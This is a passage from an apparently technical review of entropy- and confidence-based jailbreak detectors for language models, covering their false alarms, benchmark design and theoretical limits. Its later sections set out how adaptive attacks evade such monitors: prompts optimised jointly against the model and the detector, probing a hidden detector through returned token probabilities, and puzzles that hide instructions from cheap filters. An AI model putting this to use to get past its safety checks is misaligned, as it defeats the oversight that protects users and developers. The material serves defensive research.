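A detector could also flag both unusually high and unusually low confidence. This wouldn't help much on Llama 2, where benign prompts are already near the top of the scale. To keep false positives at 5%, the defender would also have to split that allowance between the two ends and set a stricter threshold at each. CPD involves a similar trade-off. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a one-sided statistic that accumulates rises in prompt entropy, so an attack written in unusually predictable text would leave the total near zero.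 A second total for falls would cover that case but cause more false alarms.

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) compares two versions of a defence that inserts a safety reminder into a reasoning model's chain of thought, one triggered by entropy above a threshold and the other by entropy below it. Across four thresholds, triggering below gave higher safety scores, though there was a trade-off with refusing harmless prompts. This is evidence about when a reminder works, not about whether attacks lower entropy. Predictable tokens are common in any text, so a low-entropy trigger may have more chances to insert the reminder.

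Comparing each prompt with its own baseline, as TERM does for attention entropy, removes some of the differences between prompts, but it doesn't settle whether a jailbreak will raise or lower uncertainty. Dang and colleagues found that benign prompts also produce fluctuations and can activate the intervention, and their running signal caught almost no attacks until they reversed it.

### An experiment that could decide

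Much of the doubt about the cause comes from comparing different attacks on different models. Following one attack as it improves would be more informative. A researcher could run GCG against Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco and save the prompt every few steps of the search. For each saved prompt, they would record the first-token distribution, sample perhaps a hundred answers at temperature 1, and have a judge label each answer as compliance or refusal. Sampling many answers estimates how likely compliance is, whereas a single answer at temperature 0 shows only whether compliance or refusal is more likely.

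If partial success is the cause, entropy should rise as the compliance rate rises towards 50% and fall as it approaches 100%. If strange text is the cause, entropy should rise when the suffix turns to gibberish and stay high even after the attack succeeds every time. Guanaco would be the most useful of the three models, because high entropy at a compliance rate near 100% would rule out leftover refusal as the main cause in that model.

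The researcher would also need the first-token distributions for benign prompts on each model, to see whether baseline differences are enough to reverse the direction. Running reworded versions of the same saved prompts would show whether the disagreement that LightDefense measures rises or falls along the way. Nikolenko and colleagues plan to add labels for success and refusal in future work, and adding those labels to existing attack collections would be an easy first step.

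## Does the signal detect harm or only unusual text?

Even with the right direction, a detector may be measuring something other than danger. A high AUROC has at least three possible explanations:

- **Harmful intent.** The score rises when the user asks for something dangerous, however they word it.
- **An attack.** The score rises when the prompt contains a jailbreak, such as a GCG suffix or a role-play, whatever the request inside it.
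- **A difference between datasets.** The score rises with length, topic, format or writing style, which happen to differ between the attacks and the benign prompts in the experiment.

If every attack in a benchmark had more than 100 words and every benign prompt had fewer than 20, a detector that only counted words would have an AUROC of 1.00. In a real service, the same detector would flag anyone who pasted in a long letter and miss every short attack.

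Four kinds of prompt are enough to tell a detector of harmful intent from a detector of attacks:

| Request | Plain | Inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How to bake bread | How to bake bread, inside a DAN role-play |
| Harmful | How to build a bomb | How to build a bomb, inside a DAN role-play |

A detector of harmful intent should flag both bomb prompts, and a detector of attacks should flag both role-plays. Many benchmarks contain only plain harmless requests and harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Either detector can score perfectly on those benchmarks, and so can one that only counts words. The SENTRY experiment added plain harmful requests, but not harmless requests inside a jailbreak.

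The Cipher results for FJD show how much a difference between datasets can contribute to a detector's score. Chen and colleagues used no benign prompts in Cipher's format. On Llama 2 7B, reversed prompt perplexity would have an AUROC of 0.993 on Cipher, about the same as FJD's 0.99. On Vicuna 7B, it would have 0.97, against 0.86 for FJD. A detector can therefore do very well on this test just by recognising the format. FJD may detect more than the format, but testing this would require harmless questions in the same cipher.

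### The JailbreakBench control

Nikolenko and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their entropy traces. They replaced the ordinary benign prompts, from UltraChat, with JailbreakBench's benign set, which contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC of monotonicity, their best measure on Llama and Qwen, fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen, and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. Each cell below gives the AUROC with UltraChat, then with JailbreakBench.

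| Harmful prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.47 |
| HarmBench | 0.96 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.45 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.39 |

They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful. They call the result a diagnostic rather than a failure, because the two groups of prompts overlap and most prompts in ordinary use are routine requests. In their view, the score only compares a prompt with a chosen benign set and can't detect malicious content in absolute terms.

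The first part of this reading is convincing, but overlap explains only some of the numbers. Complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5, which is close to the AdvBench results. With StrongREJECT on Llama, the AUROC is 0.09, so the score separates the two groups very well but in the wrong direction, rating the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one in 91% of pairs.

The Llama results fit a single ranking of the datasets, from least to most suspicious: WildJailbreak's benign prompts, UltraChat, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, and then JailbreakBench's benign prompts and AdvBench at about the same level. JailbreakBench's benign prompts rank above two harmful datasets, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, so the ranking must reflect some property other than harm.

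Prompt length is a plausible alternative explanation for the signal. If entropy fell steadily over the first ten tokens of every prompt and then fluctuated around a lower level with no trend, Kendall's tau would be about −0.98 for a 12-token prompt and −0.19 for a 100-token prompt. On Llama, the short prompt would therefore look far more harmful.

Monotonicity may depend on length too. The main text defines it as the share of steps in the typical direction, but the appendix describes it as the upward changes in entropy relative to the total variation, which is the sum of all changes regardless of direction. Under the appendix's definition, with $V$ for the total variation,

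$$\text{upward share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H_{\text{last}} - H_{\text{first}}}{2V}$$

Longer prompts have a larger $V$, which moves the share closer to one half. If entropy ends 5 units below where it started and changes by 1.5 units per step on average, the share is 0.35 for a 12-token prompt and 0.48 for a 100-token prompt.

The four JailbreakBench prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues print are eight to eleven words long, similar to a typical AdvBench request. The researchers leave comparisons with simple detectors based on length, wording and topic to future work, so it remains a guess that length explains the results. Calculating the AUROC of the word count on the same nine pairs of datasets would be an easy way to check.

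Mislabelled prompts are another possible explanation. One of the "benign" prompts asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, which could easily be phishing. But mislabelling alone seems unable to explain an AUROC of 0.09, because we would expect a value near 0.5 even if every prompt in the set were harmful.

On Llama, JailbreakBench's benign prompts score about as high as AdvBench's harmful ones, so a threshold low enough to catch most of AdvBench would probably also flag most of the benign prompts. Nurses, lawyers and security staff make requests like these at work. The point about routine use is still fair for a service that receives only casual conversation.

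### False alarms on look-alike prompts

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing detectors on "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are benign but resemble harmful ones. One example is a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Then they replaced the ordinary prompts with ones from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

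The researchers' own detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records how far down the list the nearest benign ones appear. An anomaly detector trained on benign prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks. The last column shows false alarms after the researchers added OR-Bench prompts to a detector's benign training data.

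| Detector | What it examines | GCG attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench flagged | OR-Bench flagged after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | A second model's judgement | 99% | 4% | 55% | 26% |
| HSF | Hidden states | 38% | 5% | 32% | 27% |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 90% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 83% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
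| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 95% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| SaP | Hidden states | 73% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| MTK | Hidden states | 95% | 5% | 2% | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe a sharp increase in false alarms for most detectors. The rate did rise sharply for SelfDefend and HSF, and it roughly doubled for the two gradient methods, but it hardly changed for the other three. The source of the signal doesn't explain the difference, because HSF, HiddenDetect and SaP all use hidden states.

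The difference in false alarms may depend more on what each detector looks for. SelfDefend asks a language model to judge the request, and it flagged over half of the harmless look-alikes. SmoothLLM checks whether small changes to the prompt break an attack. A harmless question about shoplifting contains no attack to break, and SmoothLLM flagged only 4% of the look-alikes.

MTK had an advantage because 200 of its 800 benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench. It is fairer to compare its 2% with the last column, where SmoothLLM matches it and SaP does better. MTK still has the best overall balance, because the extra training reduced the share of attacks caught from 95% to 81% for SmoothLLM and from 73% to 41% for SaP.

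None of the detectors in the table sets a threshold on token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues rate the perplexity filter as weak on look-alikes but leave it out of this test. That rating is questionable, because the shopkeeper's question is ordinary English and should have ordinary perplexity. First-token detectors are more likely to wrongly flag it, because a cautious model may be undecided between helping the shopkeeper and refusing, and FJD treats the resulting drop in confidence as a sign of a jailbreak. Testing FJD and SPD on OR-Bench would show how often this happens.

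Another result in the same paper suggests that the choice of benign prompts can matter a lot. If SmoothLLM catches 95% of attacks and flags 6% of benign prompts, its AUROC must be at least 0.89, because a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt at least $0.95 \times 0.94 = 89\%$ of the time. But in the paper's main comparison, SmoothLLM's AUROC on GCG was 0.55 for Llama 2 7B, apparently the same model. The benign prompts in that comparison came from OR-Bench and from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Either SmoothLLM gives ToxicChat's harmless prompts much higher scores than Dolly's, or the two tests differ in some other way.

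### What each benign set rules out

The evaluations of the four main output-based methods control for different things:

| Method | Benign prompts | What the design controls for | What could still separate the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FJD | PureDove, Open-Platypus, SuperGLUE | Some of the quirks of any single dataset | Topic, length, format |
| SPD | AlpacaEval, QNLI | Agreeable openings, and attacks that the model refused | Topic, length, format |
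| CPD | TyDiQA, OpenOrca | Average perplexity and, in part, language | Length, topic |
| LightDefense | XSTest's safe prompts | Alarming words and topics | The format of a jailbreak |

Candogan and colleagues ruled out refusals and agreeable openings as explanations for SPD's scores, but everyday requests and factual questions differ from jailbreaks in many other ways.

LightDefense has the best control for topic, because Yang and colleagues tested it on XSTest's safe prompts, and Vicuna still answered nearly all of them. But those prompts are short, plain questions, so the result is weak evidence of how LightDefense would handle harmless prompts that use role-play or a cipher.

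Matching benign prompts to attacks on perplexity, as CPD's benchmark does, can leave another difference between them uncontrolled or even increase it. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues aimed for benign perplexities equal to, double and triple those of the attacks. CPD's false positive rate fell from 29% to 20% and then 18%, while it still caught 83% to 84% of attacks. The false positive rate of a 15-token perplexity window rose from 37% to 49% and then 99%.

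They attribute CPD's improvement to benign prompts having steady entropy even when their perplexity is high. Prompt length could also have contributed. Alon and Kamfonas found that benign prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short, and in a short prompt CPD's running total has few tokens over which to build up. The benign prompts chosen for higher perplexity may therefore have been shorter, and so easier to tell from attacks.

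CPD also needs a test on harmless prompts that change partway through. Some OpenOrca instructions may include a passage of text, but the benchmark has no set of prompts in which an ordinary question is followed by, for example, an error log or a list of product codes. Such a prompt could produce the same lasting rise in entropy as an optimised suffix.

### Other languages, code and long prompts

CPD's benign prompts include questions in many languages, but the results don't show how often it flags prompts in each language. In the separate perplexity test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out Swahili and Finnish because of their extreme tokenization. A public service can't exclude users who write in those languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false positive rates across languages and subjects before relying on the detector.

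Testing an attack in another language doesn't fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues include one that translates harmful requests into Zulu, and MTK's AUROC on it was between 0.91 and 0.95 on four models. But the benign prompts came from ToxicChat and OR-Bench, not from a set of harmless Zulu questions. A program that only recognised Zulu would probably do well on this test, even though it would flag harmless Zulu prompts too.

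The clearest warning about code comes from SPD, which flagged about two thirds of the prompts in an unfamiliar coding dataset on Vicuna but almost none on Llama 2. Yang and colleagues tested LightDefense on MT-Bench, whose eight categories include coding and role-play, but they report only the overall score, which fell by 0.31 points on Llama 2. If the whole loss were in one category, that category's score would have fallen by about 2.5 points out of ten.

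A long, harmless prompt could set off CPD's alarm by chance, even if nothing in it is unusual. With zero slack, the running total behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero, and such a walk eventually reaches any threshold. If the standardised entropies were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average number of tokens needed to reach the threshold would be roughly its square. For the threshold of 43.9 used as an illustration on Llama 2 7B, that is about 2,000 tokens, or three pages of text. Real entropies aren't independent, so the true figure will differ. A positive slack would make these false alarms less likely, but it would also make CPD miss weaker attacks.

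Conversations with several turns can easily reach this length. Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed CPD for one system prompt and one user message, so a developer would have to decide whether to restart the total at each turn. Restarting avoids the build-up but makes it easier to spread an attack over several messages.

### When detecting attacks is enough

An attack detector doesn't have to recognise harm if the model already refuses plain harmful requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary and malicious requests have similar entropies before anyone adds a suffix, so CPD is not meant to flag a plain request for a bomb. It relies on the model to refuse that request and is meant to catch the version with a suffix.

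This argument works only if the model reliably refuses harmful requests. It is reasonable for Llama 2, which began nearly all its answers to plain harmful instructions with a refusal. It is much weaker for the DeepSeek model in the SENTRY experiment, which appeared to answer 94% of plainly harmful prompts. Someone using that model usually wouldn't need a jailbreak, so there would be no attack to detect.

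Detection also depends on harmless users rarely writing anything that resembles an attack. This is a safe assumption for GCG, since hardly anyone adds a string of optimised gibberish to a harmless question, and refusing the few who do causes little harm. But it doesn't hold well for role-play, fiction, ciphers and translated text, which all have ordinary uses. For example, a novelist who asks the model to speak as a villain may frame the request in much the same way as an attacker.

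Detection also requires the attack to leave a trace that is separate from the request. An optimised suffix does, but a persuasive rewording may not, because the whole prompt can be fluent and consistent in style.

This argument doesn't apply to the entropy-trace results, because they come from plain harmful requests, which the argument assumes the model will refuse on its own.

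## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

Most of the attacks described so far don't account for the detector. GCG, for example, searches for a suffix that jailbreaks the model, regardless of whether a detector would flag it. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for prompts that jailbreak the model without being flagged.

Researchers can test a detector in three ways, which differ in what the attacker knows:

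- In a static test, the attacks target the undefended model.
- In a transfer test, the attacker can't reach the target model, so develops the attacks on a different model and hopes they carry over.
- In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the target model and the detector, and aims at both together.

A detector that does well in a static test can recognise attacks that were not designed to evade it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences which look strong against fixed sets of attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them.

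### Which tests the methods have faced

| Method | Hardest test reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FJD | Adaptive, on Vicuna 7B | AUROC of 0.48 |
| CPD | Static, with some attacks tuned against other defences | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 |
| LightDefense | Static | 0% to 2% of attacks succeeded |
| TERM | Static | 89% to 98% of attacks blocked on the three main models |
| Entropy traces | Plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak | Mean AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94 for monotonicity |

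The entry for LightDefense differs from the paper's own description. Yang and colleagues class GCG as an adaptive attack, by which they mean one designed to target a given defence. But they used the existing GCG method to generate prompts for the target models, which they say is meant to get an agreeable answer from the model, and they don't describe any attack on LightDefense itself. Their results also suggest that the GCG prompts weren't adapted to the defences. A plain perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 0%, and an attack adapted to that filter would probably have got past it at least occasionally.

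CPD's benchmark comes closer to an adaptive test. One of its attacks balances getting a harmful answer against keeping the prompt readable, which makes it an adaptive attack on perplexity filters. Some of its GCG suffixes are also designed to evade Llama Guard, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that these lower Llama Guard's detection rate. But none of the attacks in their main experiments is designed to keep down the entropy that CPD sums.

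Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran the same user messages through all six models, so a suffix optimised for one model was presumably a transferred attack on the others. The benchmark labels a prompt as an attack if it contains a suffix, whether or not the suffix worked, so the results don't show how well CPD detects the suffixes that still worked after transfer.

Nikolenko et al. and Dang et al. both leave adaptive attacks to future work, but there is reason to expect both defences to be vulnerable to them. Entropy traces seem to reflect how a prompt is put together more than what it asks for, so an attacker can reword the prompt without changing the request. TERM compares attention entropy with a baseline from the end of the prompt, and the attacker may have written much of that text. CPD takes its baseline from the system prompt, which is harder to tamper with.

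### FJD against an attacker who knows it

Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive version of GCG against FJD on Vicuna 7B. They also developed adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and Guanaco and transferred them to Vicuna. The table includes their ordinary GCG result for comparison.

| What the attacker has | AUROC of FJD on Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|
| Vicuna, but not FJD (ordinary GCG) | 0.73 |
| FJD, with Llama 2 in place of Vicuna | 0.90 |
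| FJD, with Guanaco in place of Vicuna | 0.89 |
| Both Vicuna and FJD | 0.48 |

The exact AUROC in the last row is 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the lower AUROCs for plain first-token confidence were still informative, because a defender could reverse the score. Reversing this one would give only 0.524, so almost no signal is left.

This result is unsurprising given how FJD works. FJD flags prompts that leave the model unsure of its first token, while GCG is designed to make the model confident in an agreeable first token. Making a jailbreak more effective will therefore often make it harder for FJD to detect. FJD's added instruction is meant to help distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts, but an attacker who knows about the instruction can take it into account when designing the jailbreak.

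The test covers only one model, on which FJD was already weak against GCG. On Llama 2 7B, FJD detected ordinary GCG almost perfectly, and stronger refusal training might make it harder to push the model into confident compliance. Chen and colleagues don't report an adaptive test on Llama 2 or against FJD-LI, the version with a learned instruction. They also don't report how many of the adaptive attacks obtained a harmful answer. If many failed because they had to evade FJD, the AUROC makes the threat look larger than it is.

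The transferred attacks have the same gap, which here favours FJD. FJD caught them more easily than ordinary GCG attacks, even though the attacker knew about FJD. This is probably because a suffix developed on Llama 2 works badly on Vicuna, adding strange text to the prompt without pushing the model firmly towards compliance. If most of these attacks failed, catching them had little value, and an AUROC of 0.90 overstates the protection.

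### Can a developer keep the detector secret?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge can break FJD "to some degree". They suggest that developers hide the detection method, and they argue that transferred attacks are more common in practice.

The transfer test supports hiding the model rather than the detector, because the attacker in that test knew about FJD but lacked access to Vicuna. Against ordinary GCG, where the attacker has the model but doesn't know about the detector, the AUROC was only 0.73.

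Hiding the model is realistic for a company that keeps its weights private. It isn't possible for a service that runs an unmodified open model, since the attacker can download the same weights. Fine-tuning an open model gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on the public version may still work.

FJD's method and code are public, so a developer can keep only the added instruction, the temperature and the threshold secret. On Llama 2, several quite different instructions worked about equally well against AutoDAN, which suggests that an attack developed with a guessed instruction might also work against the real one. A learned instruction would be a better secret, because each developer could train a new one and replace it if it leaked. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything except a key, and they make the key easy to change.

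An attacker can also learn about a hidden detector by using the service. If the service blocks flagged prompts, the attacker can tell from each response whether the prompt passed. Some services also return token probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested FJD on GPT-3.5 by reading these through OpenAI's public interface, and other customers could do the same. If a provider ran FJD and returned the probabilities it used, an attacker could work out a prompt's score without knowing the added instruction. The provider could prevent this by withholding the probabilities, but customers who use them for other purposes would lose them too.

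Keeping the detector secret still makes an attack slower and more expensive, and a provider can ban accounts that send many suspicious prompts. Secrecy is a reasonable extra precaution for a hosted service with private weights, but it helps much less when the detector runs on a public model.

### Adaptive attacks on hidden-state and gradient detectors

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, ran the most extensive adaptive tests on comparable detectors. Their attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients and to the detector. For each detector, they adapted GCG to seek both a harmful answer and a low suspicion score. The thresholds again flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts.

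In the table, "undetected harm" is the estimated share of attacks that both obtain a harmful answer and escape detection.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG caught: Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG caught: Llama 2 | Undetected harm: Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG caught: Vicuna | Undetected harm: Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
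| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

On Vicuna, the other four detectors caught almost none of the adaptive attacks. HiddenDetect and SaP did well in a static test on Llama 2, but the adaptive attack defeated them there too. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the detectors monitoring only part of the network, which leaves the attacker free to use the rest.

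These failures may be typical. Zhang and colleagues compared 19 earlier defences and judged that resistance to adaptive attacks was a relevant criterion for 15 of them. They rated only GradCuff, SmoothLLM and JailGuard as resistant. The detectors they attacked did not include these three, so the comparison doesn't show whether those ratings are correct.

MTK did far better, but its reported rates of undetected harm may be too low. Zhang and colleagues calculate undetected harm by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed. On Vicuna, an 88% success rate and a 15% miss rate give 13%. This calculation is correct only if MTK is as likely to catch an attack that works as one that fails. If it mainly catches attacks that fail, undetected harm on Llama 2 could be as high as 24%, the share of attacks it missed.

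The sample may also have been small. On Llama 2, the researchers tried three versions of the attack on MTK, each with nine settings for the weight given to evasion. For two of the versions, 17 of the 18 detection rates match a whole number of prompts out of 21, after rounding. That would be very unlikely with hundreds of prompts per setting, yet the paper describes a test set with 500 attacks. The 76% figure comes from one of these settings, so it may represent 16 prompts out of 21. In that case, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 90%.

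The type of attack also gave MTK some protection. MTK's score depends on rankings, which change in whole-number steps, so a gradient-based search can't optimise it directly, and the researchers had to optimise substitutes instead. All three versions of the attack build on GCG, which uses gradients. An attack that searches without gradients, as AutoDAN and PAIR do, could use MTK's actual score and might do better.

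Even a low rate of undetected harmful answers can add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 13% chance of producing one, ten independent attempts would give the attacker a 75% chance of getting at least one.

None of these detectors uses token probabilities, so the results apply to FJD, SPD and CPD only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in one respect, because the model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state, so an attacker who can steer hidden states can also steer the token distribution. In addition, HiddenDetect and FJD both reduce a prompt to one number and compare it with a threshold.

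An attacker has more freedom against a detector that uses hidden states than against one that uses first-token confidence. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a prompt can look safe in the directions the detector checks and still lead to a harmful answer. First-token confidence is tied more closely to what the model is about to write. This could make it harder to manipulate, but it helps an attacker evade FJD, which treats confident compliance as safe.

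MTK's better result doesn't apply to detectors that read one position, because MTK uses every layer. CPD is slightly similar to MTK in that it also combines many measurements, but it adds them into a total that a gradient-based search could optimize.

### Why a single score is exposed, and what evasion costs

An attacker needs only one prompt that jailbreaks the model and gets past the detector, and there are usually many ways to phrase a request or build a jailbreak around it. If the model is public, an attacker who knows how the detector works can also calculate its score for each prompt in private. Failed attempts then take only computing time, and the developer never sees them.

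This is enough to weaken a good detector even without a clever search. If a detector catches 95% of working jailbreaks and its mistakes are independent, an attacker with 20 different working prompts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and with 100 prompts the chance is above 99%. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a detector that recognises one GCG suffix will probably recognise the next. But the attacker can then switch to another type of attack. For example, AutoDAN succeeded against an SPD detector trained only on GCG.

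The main counterargument is that evasion makes the attack less effective. An attacker who must evade the detector as well as jailbreak the model has fewer prompts to choose from, and the excluded prompts may include some of the best jailbreaks. For example, the GCG suffixes that Jain and colleagues tuned to pass a perplexity filter had almost no effect on the model.

The tests of MTK on Llama 2 partly support a trade-off between evading detection and obtaining harmful answers. In one version of the attack, MTK's detection rate fell to 29% when evasion had the most weight, but only 21% of the attacks obtained a harmful answer. In another version, the success rate fell from 75% at the lowest weight to zero or nearly zero once evasion had a moderate weight. The third version shows much less of a trade-off, since 54% to 72% of attacks succeeded at every setting while MTK caught 71% to 95% of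 them. Across all 27 settings, no more than 19% of attacks both escaped detection and obtained a harmful answer.

The other four detectors were easy to evade. The adaptive attacks on them still obtained harmful answers 57% to 81% of the time on Llama 2 and 81% to 92% on Vicuna. Evasion can also become easier as search methods improve, as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter showed for perplexity filters.

A detector hinders an attacker more if its score is tied to something the jailbreak needs. FJD probably hinders attackers very little, because many attacks already aim to make the model confident in an agreeable opening. LightDefense may not hinder them much either, since a fragile jailbreak could keep it switched off even if the attacker made no effort to evade it.

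Evading CPD might weaken the attack more. If attacks do favour high-entropy positions, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest, keeping entropy low would leave the attacker with fewer options and probably a weaker suffix. But their suggestion is an intuition, and CUSUM performed better with negative log-likelihood, which raises doubts about whether entropy is what matters. An adaptive test that reported both detection and attack success would show how much evasion weakens the attack.

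### Theoretical limits on cheap filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They assume that the innocent prompts are varied and that the filter must let nearly all of them through. Developers can train the filter on real data and on the model's responses to test prompts, but once deployed, it must run much faster than the model and without full access to the model's weights.

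The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s for hiding a message. A puzzle is quick to make, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computation, and the steps have to be done in order, so extra computers don't help much. In the proof, the message is a harmful instruction, and the prompt that carries it looks ordinary. If the puzzle takes a million steps to open, a model that runs for a million steps can find the instruction and follow it, but a filter that stops after ten thousand steps can't detect that the prompt contains a harmful instruction.

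Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model shares a secret key with malicious users, even filters that run longer than the model can fail, as long as they run in polynomial time (which rules out breaking the cryptography by brute force). They prove similar limits for filters that rewrite prompts and for some filters that check the model's answers.

If secure time-lock puzzles are possible, the theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses can become real ones, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Cipher attacks are a milder example from language models. A small filter may be unable to decode a cipher that a larger model has learned, so the request gets through to the larger model.

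The theorem doesn't directly cover FJD or CPD. These detectors add little to a computation that the model performs anyway, but the theorem counts all the computation behind a filter's decision, including the model's part. A perplexity filter that uses GPT-2 to protect a much larger model fits the theorem's assumptions, but a score from the larger model's own forward pass generally doesn't.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Token probabilities give a detector partial access, since they depend on the whole network but show only its final step.

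A detector that reads only the first token may still face a similar limit when the model writes a long chain of thought. Suppose a model processes a 500-token prompt and then writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and answer. If each token takes about the same amount of computation, the detector decides after roughly 5% of the work. If the model opened the puzzle only after that, the first token's probabilities would give no usable sign of the hidden instruction. This goes beyond what Ball and colleagues prove, but it follows from the same reasoning. TERM and SafeProbing keep taking measurements while the model writes, so they could still react once it had opened the puzzle.

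Access to all of the model's computation would remove this obstacle, but it wouldn't make a detector robust. FJD's adaptive test used no cryptography or specially constructed model, and GCG still reduced the detector's performance to chance.

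## Stand-alone defence or first filter: cost, access and error rates

A developer can use an uncertainty score alone to decide which prompts the model refuses, or use it to choose which prompts go to a slower, more accurate check. The main attraction in both cases is that the score takes little computation, though the published timings don't all cover the same steps.

### What the timings include

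Chen and colleagues timed FJD and three competitors on Llama 2:

| Method | Extra passes through a model | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 394 s | – |
| FJD | 0 | 396 s | 0.5% |
| GradSafe | 1, plus gradients | 405 s | 3% |
| Perplexity filter | 1 | 412 s | 5% |
| SmoothLLM | 10 | 1,568 s | 298% |

FJD adds almost no computation, but GradSafe and the perplexity filter also add little. An extra pass over a prompt takes little time compared with generating an answer, so FJD saves a lot of time only compared with methods that generate extra answers. In choosing between FJD and GradSafe, accuracy matters more than the nine-second difference in time.

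Yang and colleagues report that LightDefense takes 1.01 times as long per generated token as the undefended model. That is plausible for adjusting the first three tokens of an answer, but not for computing the uncertainty score, which requires the model to answer several altered versions of the prompt. If every answer has 300 tokens, answering the original prompt and five altered versions takes 1,800 tokens, whereas a 1% overhead is equivalent to only three extra tokens. Yang and colleagues don't state whether their timing includes the altered versions, but it probably covers only the adjustment.

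The same doubt applies to another entropy-based defence, which Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, built around extra comparisons. For each prompt, a second model writes "mirrors", which are harmless texts of similar length and grammar. MirrorShield then compares the protected model's attention entropy $H$ on the prompt $p$ and on two mirrors, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$\text{RIU} = \frac{|H(m_1) - H(m_2)|}{|H(p) - H(m_1)|}$$

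MirrorShield divides the difference in entropy between two mirrors by the difference between the prompt and a mirror. For a harmless prompt, the two differences should be about equal, so the ratio should be near 1. If the mirrors have entropies of 2.0 and 2.1 and a jailbreak has 2.5, the mirrors differ by 0.1 and the jailbreak differs from the first mirror by 0.5, so the ratio is 0.2. When the ratio is below about 0.8, MirrorShield simplifies or re-queries the prompt until the ratio rises.

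Across ten attacks on Vicuna, MirrorShield cut the average success rate from 73% to 4%, compared with 8% for SafeDecoding. However, its accuracy is sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a test on 200 prompts, accuracy was 97% at a threshold of 0.8 and 75% at 0.9.

Pu and colleagues report that the defended model takes about 1.06 times as long per token as the undefended one. But the defence generates its mirrors with a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model, larger than the 7B Llama 2 it protects, and then checks them with a model such as GPT-4o. These steps seem unlikely to add only 6%. The same table lists a ratio of 0.98 for the perplexity filter, which would mean that an extra check made the model faster, so the ratio seems a poor measure of total overhead.

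The MirrorShield and LightDefense papers also give identical ratios, to two decimals, for SafeDecoding and for paraphrasing, although one used a 13B Vicuna and the other a 7B one. Both papers probably reuse figures from earlier work, so the timings are weak evidence about which defence is faster.

A better measure is the time a defence adds to a whole response. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measures this for combinations of two or three defences, relative to Llama 3 8B's average response time on one type of graphics card. It also measures how much each combination reduces attacks and harms ordinary answers.

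### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are attacks, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign prompts. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 4,950 of the 99,000 benign prompts. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct:

$$\frac{900}{900 + 4{,}950} \approx 15\%$$

If attacks made up 0.1% of prompts, the share would drop below 2%. The next table applies the 1% attack rate to error rates from the original experiments on the detectors.

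| Detector | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD on Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.3% | 77% |
| SPD on Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% | 7% |
| FJD on Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 93% | 13% | 7% |
| CPD on Llama 2 7B | 84% | 22% | 4% |

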